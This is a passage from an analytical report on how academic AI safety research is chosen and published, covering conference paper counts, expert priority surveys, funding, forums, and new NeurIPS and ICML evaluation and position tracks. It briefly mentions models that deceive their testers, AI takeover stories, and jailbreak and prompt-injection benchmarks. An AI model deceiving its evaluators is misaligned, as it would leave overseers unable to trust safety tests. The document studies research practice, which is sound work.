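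*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities that a broad group could accept. A committee of eight drafted it and revised it using comments from participants in an April 2025 conference attended by more than 100 people from 11 countries. The report groups technical safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and intervening after release.

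Almost any technical safety paper would fit somewhere in this scheme, so it can't show that academics are working on the wrong things. It is more useful for finding subjects that lack their own category in the conference count, such as making measurements of risk precise and repeatable, studying AI's effects on society in field tests, and helping society adapt to those effects.

### Comparing the counts with the ratings

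The table lists the conference counts next to the closest survey ratings. The categories match only roughly, and the last column is a judgement.

| Area | Conference papers, 2019–2026 | Importance / tractability in the survey | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | 657 | 4.38 / 4.00 (validating and applying methods) | Good |
| Adversarial robustness and red-teaming | 584 | Not in the top 15 | Good, but its value is disputed |
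| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 4.67 / 4.33 (weapons); 4.50 / 4.25 (cyberattacks) | Thin |
| Monitoring | 53 | 4.67 / 4.22 (language-model agents) | Thin |
| Safety among several agents | 45 | 4.57 / 3.86 (safety of interactions) | Thin |
| Control of untrusted models | 9 | 4.00 / 4.25 | Thin |
| Agent foundations (theory of rational agents) | 27 | Wide disagreement on several foundational topics | Thin, and its value is disputed |

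Experts also consider interpretability, the largest subject, important. However, they gave this rating to validating and applying interpretability methods, and the conference count doesn't separate that work from papers that propose new methods.

The four little-studied areas that experts rated highly have 162 papers between them, about a quarter as many as interpretability alone. Newness explains only part of this gap. Some of these subjects are new, and nobody could study the monitoring of language-model agents before such agents existed, but three-quarters of all the safety papers in the count are from 2025 and 2026.

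These gaps are evidence that academics neglect some important problems, but weaker evidence that novelty, benchmarks and conference deadlines are the cause. A test of whether models can help with cyberattacks produces scores and a ranking, so competition on benchmarks ought to encourage this work. If academics still write few papers about dangerous capabilities, something else may be stopping them.

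### Other reasons to leave a problem alone

Limited access may be one reason academics leave some safety problems alone. O'Brien and colleagues describe tests for dangerous capabilities as the work of leading AI companies and a small number of outside organisations and government institutes. They suggest that other researchers may lack access to the most advanced systems. Computing cost is a separate obstacle, because a group that can download a model may still not have the money to run hundreds of copies of it as agents.

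Skills probably matter most in security engineering. Controlling who can access a model's weights scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, the widest gap in the survey. Such projects can require knowledge of hardware, software security and machine learning, which few doctoral students have. Those who do may publish at security conferences, which the conference count does not include.

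The influence of funding is harder to judge. Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the conference papers, and the next most common philanthropic funder appears in ten. Those 120 are only about 5% of the safety papers, though the automated search missed some credits, and government and university money may affect many more. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum post that catalogues 18 research directions up to June 2026, reports that money and research attention rarely coincide and that one tends to follow the other by years.

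Academics may also disagree with the critics about what matters. Karanam's team at University College London asked over 4,000 computer-science researchers about their worries, and Karanam reports that the answers were very different from the existential threats in the headlines. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues asked about severe harm, so a researcher who cares most about everyday discrimination would reasonably choose other problems.

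Several of these causes can operate at once, but each should leave different evidence.

| Main cause | What we would expect to see |
| --- | --- |
| Publication rewards | Topics change when a conference changes what it accepts, even if money and access stay the same |
| Access to models | Academics take up a problem soon after companies open their models to them |
| Computing cost | Rich university groups study the expensive problems and poorer groups don't |
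| Skills | Researchers in a neighbouring field, such as hardware security, already cover the problem |
| Funding | Papers on a topic increase after new grants and decrease when the grants end |
| Disagreement | Academics who answer anonymously rank their own problem as the most important |

A survey could test whether publication rewards shape academics' choice of problem by asking which safety problem they would study if their jobs were secure. Publication rewards would look less important if most named the problem they already work on. Academics who named a different one could explain what was stopping them from studying it. However, people may not know their own motives, and someone who has spent years on a problem has reasons to think it matters.

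Another test would compare academics with safety researchers at AI companies, who have better access to models and depend less on conference papers for their careers. The conference data are public and cover subjects and affiliations, so others could make a first comparison now. It would need to include reports that companies publish themselves, because company papers at conferences have passed the same reviewers as everyone else's. Companies have commercial reasons to prefer some topics, so a difference in topics wouldn't by itself prove that conferences were responsible.

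### Demand for alignment grants

The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with partners that include other governments, charities and AI companies. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5% of the applications. The programme's total funding has reached £27 million, and another round is planned.

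Some of the funded researchers come from outside the usual safety field. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, are applying the theory of rules and incentives to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method whose results may be easier to predict. The response to the funding is evidence against the view that alignment research is scarce because hardly anyone wants to do it.

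We can learn much less from the applications about publication rewards. Researchers in most fields apply for money when someone offers it, and a first-stage application commits them to very little. The institute does not report how many of the hundreds of unsuccessful proposals were good, so we can't assume that they lacked only funding. The programme also supports computing, staff time and collaboration, and it is difficult to tell which of these had been missing. Its reviewers looked for innovation and feasibility, so applicants still had reasons to propose something new that they could finish.

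The 41 shortlisted applicants who got no grant could provide better evidence. If most of them carry out their projects anyway, money was not the main obstacle. If they return to their earlier subjects while the funded researchers pursue alignment, funding probably made the difference. The comparison would be imperfect because the institute presumably funded the stronger proposals. A follow-up could also check whether the 60 funded teams still divide their work into conference papers.

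### Is it right to start with tractable problems?

Critics think academics choose parts of the safety problem that can be studied on current systems and reported in short papers. A team can test whether a chatbot refuses a list of harmful requests and report the result in nine pages. It is much harder to design an experiment on whether people could supervise a system that understands its work better than they do. Javier Rando makes a version of this criticism when he complains about minor variations on jailbreaks.

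*How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the growth has therefore come from people outside those groups. The post recommends that funders and organisers spend less effort on increasing the number of papers and more on making existing researchers' work relevant and useful in the long term. An outsider's paper isn't necessarily less relevant, though, and the post doesn't measure how much any paper reduces risk.

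Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, defends practical work on present systems. She reports that about two-thirds of the 383 papers in the earlier review proposed or tested concrete ways to reduce a risk, and that very few dealt explicitly with human extinction. She answers the objection that fixes for today's systems won't work on a superintelligent one by arguing that safety engineering has always advanced in steps. Early aircraft inspections, for example, became strict airworthiness rules over decades as engineers learned from failures. She also thinks visible benefits now can help sustain research on more distant risks.

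The comparison with aircraft holds only if people notice failures and enough of them survive to learn from them. A crash is obvious, but a model that deceives its testers may look safe. Kasirzadeh accepts that AI presents fundamentally different challenges and claims only that the same gradual approach could guide standards for it. Gradual progress also requires results that others can build on, and most of the retested defences other than adversarial training have not provided them.

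The expert survey appears to support Kasirzadeh's side, but this is partly because it multiplies each area's importance by its tractability. Access control for model weights scores 4.75 × 2.75 = 13.1, and control of untrusted models scores 4.00 × 4.25 = 17.0, so the less important area ranks well above the more important one. A funder with $100 million and ten years might reverse that order. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their budget and time limit put long projects at a disadvantage, so they list the important but difficult areas separately.

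Many problems, though, are both important and tractable. All but one of the 53 respondents gave at least one area 4 or more on both scales. Monitoring of language-model agents, for example, scored high on both. Nine people rated it on each scale, so its scores depend less on any one person than those of the top three areas. Yet the conference count includes only 53 papers on monitoring of any kind. Neither the need to start with manageable problems nor a preference for ambitious ones explains why there are so few.

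## The case for conference standards, and the record of the alternatives

Defenders of conference standards would say that a neglected subject such as monitoring needs a good benchmark. In their view, the habits critics complain about also let thousands of researchers who have never met work on the same problem and notice each other's mistakes.

### Turning a worry into a task

The worry that AI systems may deceive people is too vague for a doctoral student to study directly. To build a benchmark for deception, someone has to decide what counts as a lie, what it means for a model to believe something, and how to observe both. The student can then test methods on the benchmark, and a supervisor with no special interest in deception can see whether they work.

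Advocates of safety benchmarks made this argument when they were still rare. They added that researchers in China and the West could compete on the same test without settling political differences, and that auditors and regulators would need something to measure. Safety benchmarks are no longer rare, and Yu and colleagues describe benchmarks as the most common response to AI risks.

Hendrycks and colleagues took a similar approach in their 2021 roadmap, which presented four problems as "ready for research" and gave concrete directions for each. The roadmap left out a full discussion of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) because, as Hendrycks explained in a forum post he co-wrote later, much of its intended audience would not have been receptive. Academics could therefore work on the problems without agreeing about extinction. But someone who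 learned about a problem from the paper might not know the full reason for studying it, and could more easily drift towards a publishable but less relevant version.

A benchmark also has to attract users. The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* treats a benchmark's success as the product of many factors, including ease of use, cost, connection to a real problem and difficulty of gaming. In an invented example, a benchmark that scores 0.9 on each of six factors has a product of 0.53, which falls to 0.06 if one score drops to 0.1. A test of a serious danger could therefore fail to attract users only because it is expensive to run.

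The advocates foresaw several of the faults that researchers later found. They warned that a crude honesty test might favour models that hide their dishonesty, and advised designers to keep the word "safety" out of benchmark names. They still preferred a bad benchmark to none, because people can criticise a published test more easily than an unstated practice. "Safetywashing" gives this view some support, because it relied on benchmarks with known scoring rules to show that many of them track general capability. However, researchers may keep using a benchmark after others have exposed its faults.

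### What authors gain from review

Reviewers ask what exactly a paper claims and how it differs from earlier work, which pushes researchers to state assumptions they could leave out when writing for friends. *The role of academia in AI safety*, a forum post, argues that publishing papers gives researchers the tight feedback they need. It also suggests that some excellent researchers who already think safety problems are important may be staying away because the problems are vague.

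Some academics who work on safety say that colleagues are too quick to call an idea unpublishable. In their experience, the author usually needs to explain the idea better and justify its claims, and both are worth doing anyway. They concede that computer science is too dismissive of speculative work. As a compromise, one of them suggests that people can sketch a very new idea loosely to find out whether it is promising, but need definitions or experiments once a large literature exists and researchers are talking past each other.

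Each paper proposing a defence against attacks had to report a number under stated limits on the attacker, which let other researchers prove it wrong. A vague claim that a model is "more secure" would have taken much longer to disprove. Reviewers did accept the papers whose defences were later broken, but this history is weaker evidence against review than it seems.

Reviewers can also apply too narrow an idea of rigour. *Rigor in AI* (2025) argues that, in addition to sound methods, rigorous work needs clearly defined concepts and conclusions that the evidence supports. A bias benchmark with sound statistics fails this standard if it is unclear what kind of bias it measures.

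### Leech's estimate of the academic contribution

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, tried to estimate how much academics unintentionally contribute to AI safety. He compared academics in related fields with the community of dedicated safety researchers, which has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. He counted university researchers in that community as members of it rather than as academics.

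He started from a rough figure of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, and multiplied it by the share of their work that is relevant to controlling very advanced systems:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work on capabilities, and S is the share on the safety of present systems. CS is the share of capabilities work that also helps with present safety, and SL is the share of present safety work that also helps with long-term safety. Leech assumed that a unit of this work is 80% less effective than a unit of dedicated work.

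The formula simplifies to SL × (S + C × CS), so the estimate is proportional to SL. Someone who thinks work on present systems has no bearing on advanced ones will set SL to zero and get an estimate of zero, however many academics there are.

If C is 80%, S and CS are both 5%, and SL is 20% (all invented values), then SR is 1.8%, or 1,620 researchers in a field of 90,000. After the discount, they are equivalent to 324 dedicated researchers. Leech cites a 2019 review of the field that covered about 110 researchers, most of them in or near the effective altruism community. With these values, academics contribute about three times as much as the dedicated community. Leech claimed only that the two contributions were of at least the same order of magnitude, and warned readers not to trust the model's averages.

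A commenter called Buck thought the discount was too small, because alignment probably needs focused attention and people trying to do something else will rarely solve its core problems. He guessed that dedicated researchers had done about 70% of the work by value. In the example, 110 dedicated researchers would then have done 70% of the work and 1,620 academics the other 30%. Each academic's work would be worth about 3% as much as a dedicated researcher's, a discount of 97%.

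Another commenter would not have been surprised if the discount for not aiming at the problem was 10% or 98%. The 1,620 academics would then be equivalent to anywhere from 1,458 dedicated researchers to 32. The comparison with the dedicated community depends on this discount, which nobody has measured.

Relying on a headcount also means assuming that progress in one area can make up for neglect in another. Another commenter pointed out that this assumption fails if safety needs progress in both, and academics have published far more conference papers on interpretability than on control. Leech called transparency the most obvious case of academic work that helps with long-term safety. But one reader who works on medical AI guessed that over 90% of research on explaining models had very little value for understanding how they work.

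But Leech also left out some advantages of academia, such as senior people who can train students and access to government money. He later concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". This seems fair, because academia is so large that even a small relevant share could matter. The estimate matters less than it did in 2020, since many more academics now work on safety deliberately. It also can't settle the dispute about conferences, because academics might contribute a lot but still less than they would under different rewards.

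### Rewards on the forums

Researchers who post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum don't have to beat a benchmark or persuade anonymous reviewers, but they still want jobs, grants and respect. In debates about whether to work in academia or industry, some participants have argued that a fast-growing safety community without agreed standards rewards people for coining terms, announcing new research directions, pleasing established insiders and producing mathematics that looks impressive but proves nothing useful.

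Lipton and Steinhardt had already described that last habit in conference papers. In the ACM Queue version of their article, they suggested three possible causes: the field's rapid growth, a shortage of reviewers, and a mismatch between good scholarship and short-term measures of success, such as attention. Growth and the pursuit of attention affect forums at least as much as conferences.

People on the forums may resist these rewards because many of them believe that nothing is more important than getting AI safety right, and would not want to distract others from better work. This may prevent deliberate careerism, but it protects less against the unintended drift towards carelessness in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation. The argument about forum rewards also rests on participants' impressions, so we can't tell whether forums are better or worse than conferences in this respect.

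Some forum users object, with good reason, to the time that conference papers take. They think preparing work for a machine-learning conference would cut their research output by half or more, and that a post in plain machine-learning language could reach the same readers. Others reply that forum authors often don't know their idea already exists, which a reviewer might have told them. Posting a preprint has some of the benefits of both approaches and makes the work easy to cite, but it brings less feedback than a review.

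### The dispute over insularity

In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by the AI news site Transformer, Celia Ford argues that safety researchers escaped academia's slowness by building their own institutions, and lost outside scrutiny as a result. She reports complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream venues and reinvent existing methods. To join the Alignment Forum, an author has to earn the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough.

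Funding is concentrated too. Ford reports that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. She discloses that it is also Transformer's main funder. Shared funders and friendships help researchers collaborate, but they also make it harder to find a reviewer with no stake in the result.

Several readers disagreed in the comments on Transformer. One said most participants in MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, publish at a main conference. Another thought the criticism was a few years out of date and doubted that academia would look less insular in a fair comparison. But a reader who runs a safety programme agreed that the community spends too little time checking its reasoning and assumptions. None of them gave figures.

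The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) suggest that the field is less uniform than its critics imply. The most common story of disaster was a takeover by an AI with the wrong goals, but some interviewees challenged its assumptions, and others worried more about inequality or a gradual loss of human control. Still, people who disagree about the danger can overlook the same problems in how they study it.

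In 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that the field has traditionally excluded the public by design. A reader replied on Transformer that people who join safety organisations without sharing their pessimism can be made to feel crazy or ostracised. A single account can't show how common this is, but it points to an advantage of conferences, where double-blind review lets unknown authors have their work considered without first earning anyone's trust.

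### Reviewers inside companies

Company researchers can skip the conferences, but their employers may restrict what they publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, and that feedback from outside the research team was mostly about appearances. He said this affected which projects people chose, because nobody wants to spend months on work that the company may not let them publish. A former OpenAI researcher also said that claims about how good AI will be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

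These are a former employee's anonymous accounts of one company, so they may not describe other companies. But the same thing happens at conferences, where researchers choose projects they expect reviewers to accept. A reviewer who wants new methods may discourage a student from attempting a replication, and a communications team may discourage a researcher from pursuing an alarming result. Suppressing alarming results seems worse for safety, because that work is more likely to concern a real danger.

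Companies also compete for benchmark scores. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech et al., 2024) describes 43 practices that can undermine reported results without amounting to fraud. It attributes them to the incentive to report a state-of-the-art result, which it says affects both researchers and companies.

### The three outlets compared

| | Conference papers | Company reports | Forum posts |
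| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | At least three months (Transformer); over four at NeurIPS 2026 (its calendar) | Fast, unless internal review delays them (judgement) | Fast, with quick discussion (Transformer) |
| Outside review | Before publication, double-blind at NeurIPS (its handbook) | No formal system (Transformer) | Public comments after posting (Transformer) |
| Correction of errors | Slow, often through another paper (judgement) | Up to the company; outsiders may lack access to the model (judgement) | Fast if a reader notices and the author responds (judgement) |
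| Reward for novelty | High, since reviewers score originality (NeurIPS handbook) | Mixed, since the company's image and products also matter (judgement) | High for new terms and directions (judgement) |
| Permanence | High, in published proceedings (judgement) | Medium, since a company can change its website (judgement) | Medium, since authors can edit posts (judgement) |

An author can post an idea on a forum, turn it into a preprint and then submit it to a conference, so the table shows what each step adds more than how separate groups of researchers differ.

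### Which faults belong to conferences

Conferences themselves impose the fixed deadlines, the page limits and the months of waiting. Their noisy yes-or-no decisions also reward people who submit many papers. People who post on a forum or a company website avoid all of this. A conference could change much of it by changing its rules.

Other faults come from competition for attention. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it starts, and that researchers have less reason to publish at conferences if their standing depends on likes. Authors who want likes have the same reasons to exaggerate and follow fashion as authors who want conference acceptance, but no reviewer asks them for missing comparisons.

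Conferences are only partly responsible for benchmark competition. Reviewers intensify it when they demand better scores, but companies would still want to top the leaderboards if conferences closed. The same is true of the preference for new results over careful checks, since a study confirming an old result would probably attract little attention on a forum or a company blog either.

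## Separate tracks for evaluations, datasets and position papers

Conferences can decide what their reviewers look for, even though they can't stop companies from competing on leaderboards. Since 2021, NeurIPS and then ICML have tried to guide their reviewers by opening separate tracks for work that doesn't fit well in their main tracks.

The organisers of a separate track can write a review form for one kind of work and recruit reviewers who know the subject. Suppose a team checks whether a test for deception gives the same results when someone rewords its questions. Reviewers using a form designed for algorithms would look for a new method and find none, while reviewers using one designed for evaluations would ask whether the check was thorough and whether people should now trust the test less, which is much closer to what the team wanted to find out.

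### Why NeurIPS opened a datasets track

Before 2021, NeurIPS accepted fewer than five papers a year that focused on new datasets, and about ten that systematically compared algorithms across many datasets. Vanschoren and Yeung (2021), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, blamed this partly on incentives, since state-of-the-art results on popular benchmarks were easier to publish than evaluations on less familiar real-world data.

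They also blamed review rules designed for algorithms. Authors often can't stay anonymous when they submit a dataset, because the website that hosts it may identify them. And reviewers need to check things that don't apply to an algorithm, such as how the authors collected the data, whether it is biased, and whether it will stay available.

The first call for papers, from NeurIPS (2021), required authors to document each dataset's collection, intended uses and maintenance, and it let reviewers see authors' names. It had two deadlines, so authors rejected in the first round could revise and resubmit that summer. The criteria still included originality and novelty, alongside impact and relevance.

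The NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track received 484 papers in 2021, its first year, and accepted 174, or 36% (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*). Submissions reached 987 in 2023 and 1,820 in 2024, when the acceptance rate was 25.3%, almost the same as the main track's. In 2025, submissions rose by only 10%, to 1,995, while the main track grew by 38%.

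If publication rewards affect what academics study, their output should change when a conference changes what it accepts. The number of dataset and benchmark papers accepted at NeurIPS rose more than tenfold in the first year of its separate track for them. NeurIPS announced the track in April 2021 and set the first deadline for early June, so much of this work must already have been under way. The increase therefore mostly shows that people were doing the work and had little chance of publishing it at NeurIPS, rather than that the track changed what they studied.

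The later growth is better evidence that the track attracted people to the subject. Submissions to it roughly quadrupled between 2021 and 2025, while the main track grew 2.3-fold between 2020 and 2025. But language models also created a demand for new tests in those years, so the growth wasn't all due to the track.

### From datasets to evaluations

In 2026, NeurIPS renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets. NeurIPS (2026) explained that conclusions about models often depend as much on what researchers measure and what they assume as on how the models are built. It wanted authors to study evaluation in its own right. The table compares the first call with those from NeurIPS (2025) and NeurIPS (2026).

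| | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Datasets and benchmarks | Data-centric research, including datasets, benchmarks and tools | The science of evaluation, including datasets |
| Authors' names | Visible to reviewers | Authors could hide them | Hidden, unless the paper centres on a dataset that can't be anonymised |
| Beating earlier results | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Explicitly unnecessary |
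| Checks of existing work | Audits of datasets | Audits of datasets | Also audits and reproductions of evaluations |
| Negative results | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| New datasets | Needed documentation, in a format of the authors' choice | Needed a standard machine-readable description | Must also explain which claims about models they support |
| Code | Benchmark results had to be reproducible | Required for benchmarks | Required if the main contribution is reusable software |
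| Deadlines | Two, separate from the main track's | Same as the main track's | Same as the main track's |

The explicit invitation to check existing evaluations matters most for safety research. There is now a track for a doctoral student who wants to find out whether a widely used safety test measures what people think it measures. A team that tests an existing filter in several languages no longer needs to invent a small change to the filter just to offer something new.

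The rule about claims could also improve new safety datasets. A well-documented collection of 10,000 harmful prompts used to be a contribution in itself. Under the 2026 rules, the authors have to explain what we could infer about a model's safety from its score on those prompts, and when we could infer nothing. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that datasets presented without such a purpose "don't meet the bar on their own".

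Even in a separate track, a student who finds that a safety test is sound has no failure to report, and reviewers still have to score the paper's significance and originality. For papers on evaluation methods, NeurIPS suggests that reviewers ask whether the method would change conclusions when applied to existing benchmarks. The question is sensible, but a method that confirms existing conclusions will do badly on it. The guidance on originality is almost the same as in the main track, where reviewers don't need to see a new method either. The tracks differ more in their review forms and in what authors submit to them.

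Hiding authors' names may help less famous groups, because a reviewer who sees a famous name may expect the dataset to become popular and rate its significance higher. NeurIPS, however, made the change so that reviewing would match the track's broader scope, since a study of a metric is as easy to anonymise as any other paper.

### Safety papers in the track

Several of the safety papers discussed earlier appeared in this track, including "Safetywashing" and the unlearning benchmark RWKU. The track also published DecodingTrust, which tested GPT models on eight aspects of trustworthiness, such as toxicity, stereotypes and privacy, and won an award at NeurIPS 2023. In 2024 the track published AgentDojo, which tests whether agents can resist prompt injections.

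The track also published JailbreakBench, which gave researchers a common set of harmful requests and a public leaderboard for attacks and defences. Earlier jailbreak papers often used different requests and definitions of success, so readers couldn't compare their results. But a leaderboard also makes it easier to publish the small improvements in success rates that Javier Rando complained about. The track can therefore reduce the pressure on safety researchers to invent new methods while adding to the pressure to improve benchmark scores.

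### More benchmarks or better ones?

Vanschoren and Yeung roughly estimated that about 80% of the papers accepted in 2021 introduced a new dataset, with or without a benchmark. NeurIPS reported a share of 84% for 2025 in a review of the track's results. The two counts may use slightly different definitions, but they show no sign of a shift from making new tests to checking old ones. A reviewer can recognise a new dataset as quickly as a new method, so the track may have replaced one kind of technical novelty with another.

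NeurIPS surveyed 851 authors and 155 reviewers from its datasets and benchmarks track after the 2025 decisions. Of the authors, 58% agreed that the year's stricter rules on data had led to fairer or more thorough reviews, but a quarter said that the quality of reviews needed to improve. Some complained that reviewers valued methodological novelty over real-world impact, and critics of the main track make a similar complaint. Of the reviewers, 11% said they had judged papers without looking at the data directly. Only about 6% of the track's 2,680 reviewers responded, and careful reviewers are probably more likely to answer a survey, so the true share could be higher.

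The organisers have also explained why these papers are difficult to judge. Scores in the track are higher and closer together than in the main track, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). The chairs think this is partly because a dataset is rarely "technically incorrect" in the way a proof or an algorithm can be, and partly because its value is a matter of opinion. They therefore asked senior area chairs to rank their papers and to write a justification for any ranked paper that had scored below the track's average of 4.25. But a benchmark can still be wrong if it doesn't measure what its name suggests, and a reviewer may not notice this in a well-documented paper.

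Two reviews of published benchmarks show how common such weaknesses are. In *BetterBench*, also a paper in the 2024 track, Anka Reuel and colleagues judged 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices, from design to maintenance, and found large differences in quality. Most of the benchmarks did not report whether differences between models were statistically significant, and most did not make it easy for others to replicate the results. The review predates the stricter rules on data and code that NeurIPS introduced in 2025.

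*Measuring what Matters*, the review of 445 language-model benchmarks, came out in the 2025 track and found similar problems on a larger scale. Only about 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so readers of the rest can't easily tell whether a model's lead is real or due to chance. About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure something with a vague or disputed definition, such as harmlessness. A model's harmlessness score depends heavily on which definition the designers adopt.

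Neither review shows whether the track made benchmarks better or worse, because neither was designed to compare papers in the track with similar papers elsewhere. Someone could make that comparison by sorting the 445 papers by venue and year. If benchmarks from the track reported uncertainty more often than those from conferences without such a track, and the gap widened after 2025, the stricter rules would probably be part of the reason. The change over time would be more informative than the gap itself, because better authors might prefer NeurIPS anyway.

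There is better evidence that the track made data easier to obtain. In 2025, more than 80% of accepted papers stored their data on one of four widely used platforms, and 77% of the reviewers who answered the survey found datasets easy to access. Software can check for broken links and missing licences but can't yet judge whether a bias score measures bias, so rules like these improve documentation more reliably than construct validity. Even documentation improved unevenly, since few authors in 2025 filled in the optional fields about biases and sensitive content. NeurIPS asked for those fields in 2026.

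### Position papers at ICML

ICML opened the first position-paper track at these conferences in 2024. Its chair, Kiri Wagstaff, announced the track in *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* (2023) and suggested topics including the AI safety community and research priorities for machine learning. The first criterion in the call is that a paper clearly states a position.

The position paper track publishes papers with high intellectual distance and no technical novelty. An early example from safety is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, published at ICML in 2024. Companies' terms of service can forbid tests that outside safety researchers want to run, and a researcher who gets around a model's safeguards may lose access to the model or face legal threats. Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue or suspend people who do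 such research in good faith and follow agreed rules. The paper drew on cases and on companies' written policies, but no experiment could have established that companies ought to make this promise.

In March 2024, months before the conference, more than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal. The letter is therefore evidence that the idea attracted support, but not that the track helped. The effect of *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, the later position paper by Rando and colleagues, should be easier to test. Someone could count how many papers on attacks state their purpose, as it recommends, before and after ICML published it in 2026. Citations would be a poor substitute, because people can cite a recommendation without following it.

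### A difficult first year at NeurIPS

NeurIPS followed ICML's example in 2025 and opened a position track to make room for arguments. The track received nearly 700 papers, fully considered 496 after withdrawals and early rejections, and accepted 40, according to NeurIPS (2025). That is about 8% of the papers considered and 6% of those submitted. The main track accepted 24.5% of its submissions that year, so the position track was much harder to get into.

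Authors complained that such a small selection was exclusive and limited the range of views. The organisers replied that they had deliberately accepted few papers so that they could give each one more attention, including new forms of presentation and help with communication. They stood by that decision for the first year, but recommended that later tracks have the resources to accept a larger share of submissions.

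The reviewing also went badly. About 35% of the reviewers didn't respond (NeurIPS, 2026), so the organisers had to find emergency replacements and sent out decisions late. Some authors missed the deadline for submitting a rejected paper elsewhere. The organisers had also replaced the usual rebuttal with a survey asking authors how they would change the paper. They defended this by citing research that rebuttals can be biased and expose reviewers to bullying, but authors were frustrated that they couldn't discuss changes with reviewers. The discussion was due to return in the 2026 track.

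In 2026, the NeurIPS position paper track also began to put more weight on how well authors argue for a position and less on whether it would start a discussion. It asked authors to support their claims with evidence, show why the topic matters now, and explain why the paper didn't belong in another track. In the track's first year, the organisers had rejected many submissions that amounted to an argument for adopting the authors' own method.

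Because authors had complained of a bias against technical topics, NeurIPS also planned to recruit reviewers for the position track from a pool shared with the other tracks. This should bring in more technical expertise, and reviewers who don't deliver their reviews can now lose access to reviews of their own papers in any track. But it weakens one reason for having a separate track, because the people who check main-track papers for new methods and baselines may now also judge position papers, which have neither.

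### AI-written papers and arXiv's rule

The position track received 969 submissions in 2026. Its rules allowed authors to use AI for copy-editing but not to write the paper. The organisers used Pangram's detector to check compliance. It divides a text into passages and estimates whether each contains AI-written text. The organisers rejected 178 papers (18.4%) outright and required evidence of the authors' own work for another 123.

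NeurIPS reported that the detector flagged every passage in 28.2% of the position papers, against 2.1% of a sample of 996 papers from the same year's evaluations track. This is a fairer comparison than the one with ICLR, because both sets of papers were submitted to the same conference at the same time. The detector found no AI-written papers among 159 that another conference had published in 2022, before ChatGPT, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the gap. The obvious explanation is that a language model can write an entire argument, but a person still has to build a dataset or run an evaluation. The position paper track also had stricter rules about AI, which makes the gap more surprising.

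The website arXiv had already acted on a similar problem in October 2025, when it announced that its computer-science section would accept review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Workshop review usually doesn't count. arXiv presented this as a change in practice rather than policy, because neither type of paper had ever been on its list of accepted content and volunteer moderators had let in the good ones at their discretion. The moderators could no longer keep up because the section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month. Most of these were little more than annotated lists of references, and language models had made them quick to write.

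The rule makes conference acceptance more valuable for position papers than for other work. Someone with a new defence can post it on arXiv before review, but someone with an argument about how the field tests its defences has to wait for acceptance or post it somewhere less visible, such as a personal website or a forum. If the 2025 track was as arbitrary as other selective reviewing, its 8% acceptance rate will have kept some good arguments off arXiv as well as out of the conference. The rule also gives conference reviewers more control over the kind of paper that critics say they are worst at judging, though it is defensible because moderators have little time to judge each paper.

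### Are the tracks second class?

A hiring committee may assume that a paper in a separate track wasn't good enough for the main one. There was some reason to worry about this in 2021, when papers from the NeurIPS datasets track appeared in separate proceedings. NeurIPS's *Datasets and Benchmarks* notes that the track's papers have been in the main proceedings since 2022. One of the four best-paper awards at NeurIPS 2025 went to a paper from the track (NeurIPS, 2025).

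The organisers responded to the worry about prestige mainly by aligning the track's deadlines, reviewing procedures and acceptance rate with those of the main track. In 2025 they said that they wanted to hold both tracks to the same rigorous standards. These changes probably help authors' careers, but a lower acceptance rate also means that more papers of similar quality are rejected. Because the track now has one deadline a year instead of two, authors can no longer fix a rejected paper and resubmit it to the same track that year.

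None of this shows how hiring committees view the tracks. A researcher could test that by giving committee members invented CVs that differ only in the track where one paper appeared. If members rated the CVs equally, prestige would be a minor problem. It may be a larger problem for position papers, because a committee might consider an argument less of an achievement than an experiment, even if the conference accepts very few position papers.

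### Opinions, CVs and the main track

Some researchers object that position papers let authors replace evidence with opinion. As written, the 2026 criteria address this objection, and the better safety position papers rely on a good deal of evidence. The organisers could test whether the criteria work by asking people who don't know which papers were accepted to list each paper's main claims and check the support for them. Technical papers also contain claims that their experiments don't support, so the organisers could run the same test on a sample from the main track to see whether position papers are worse.

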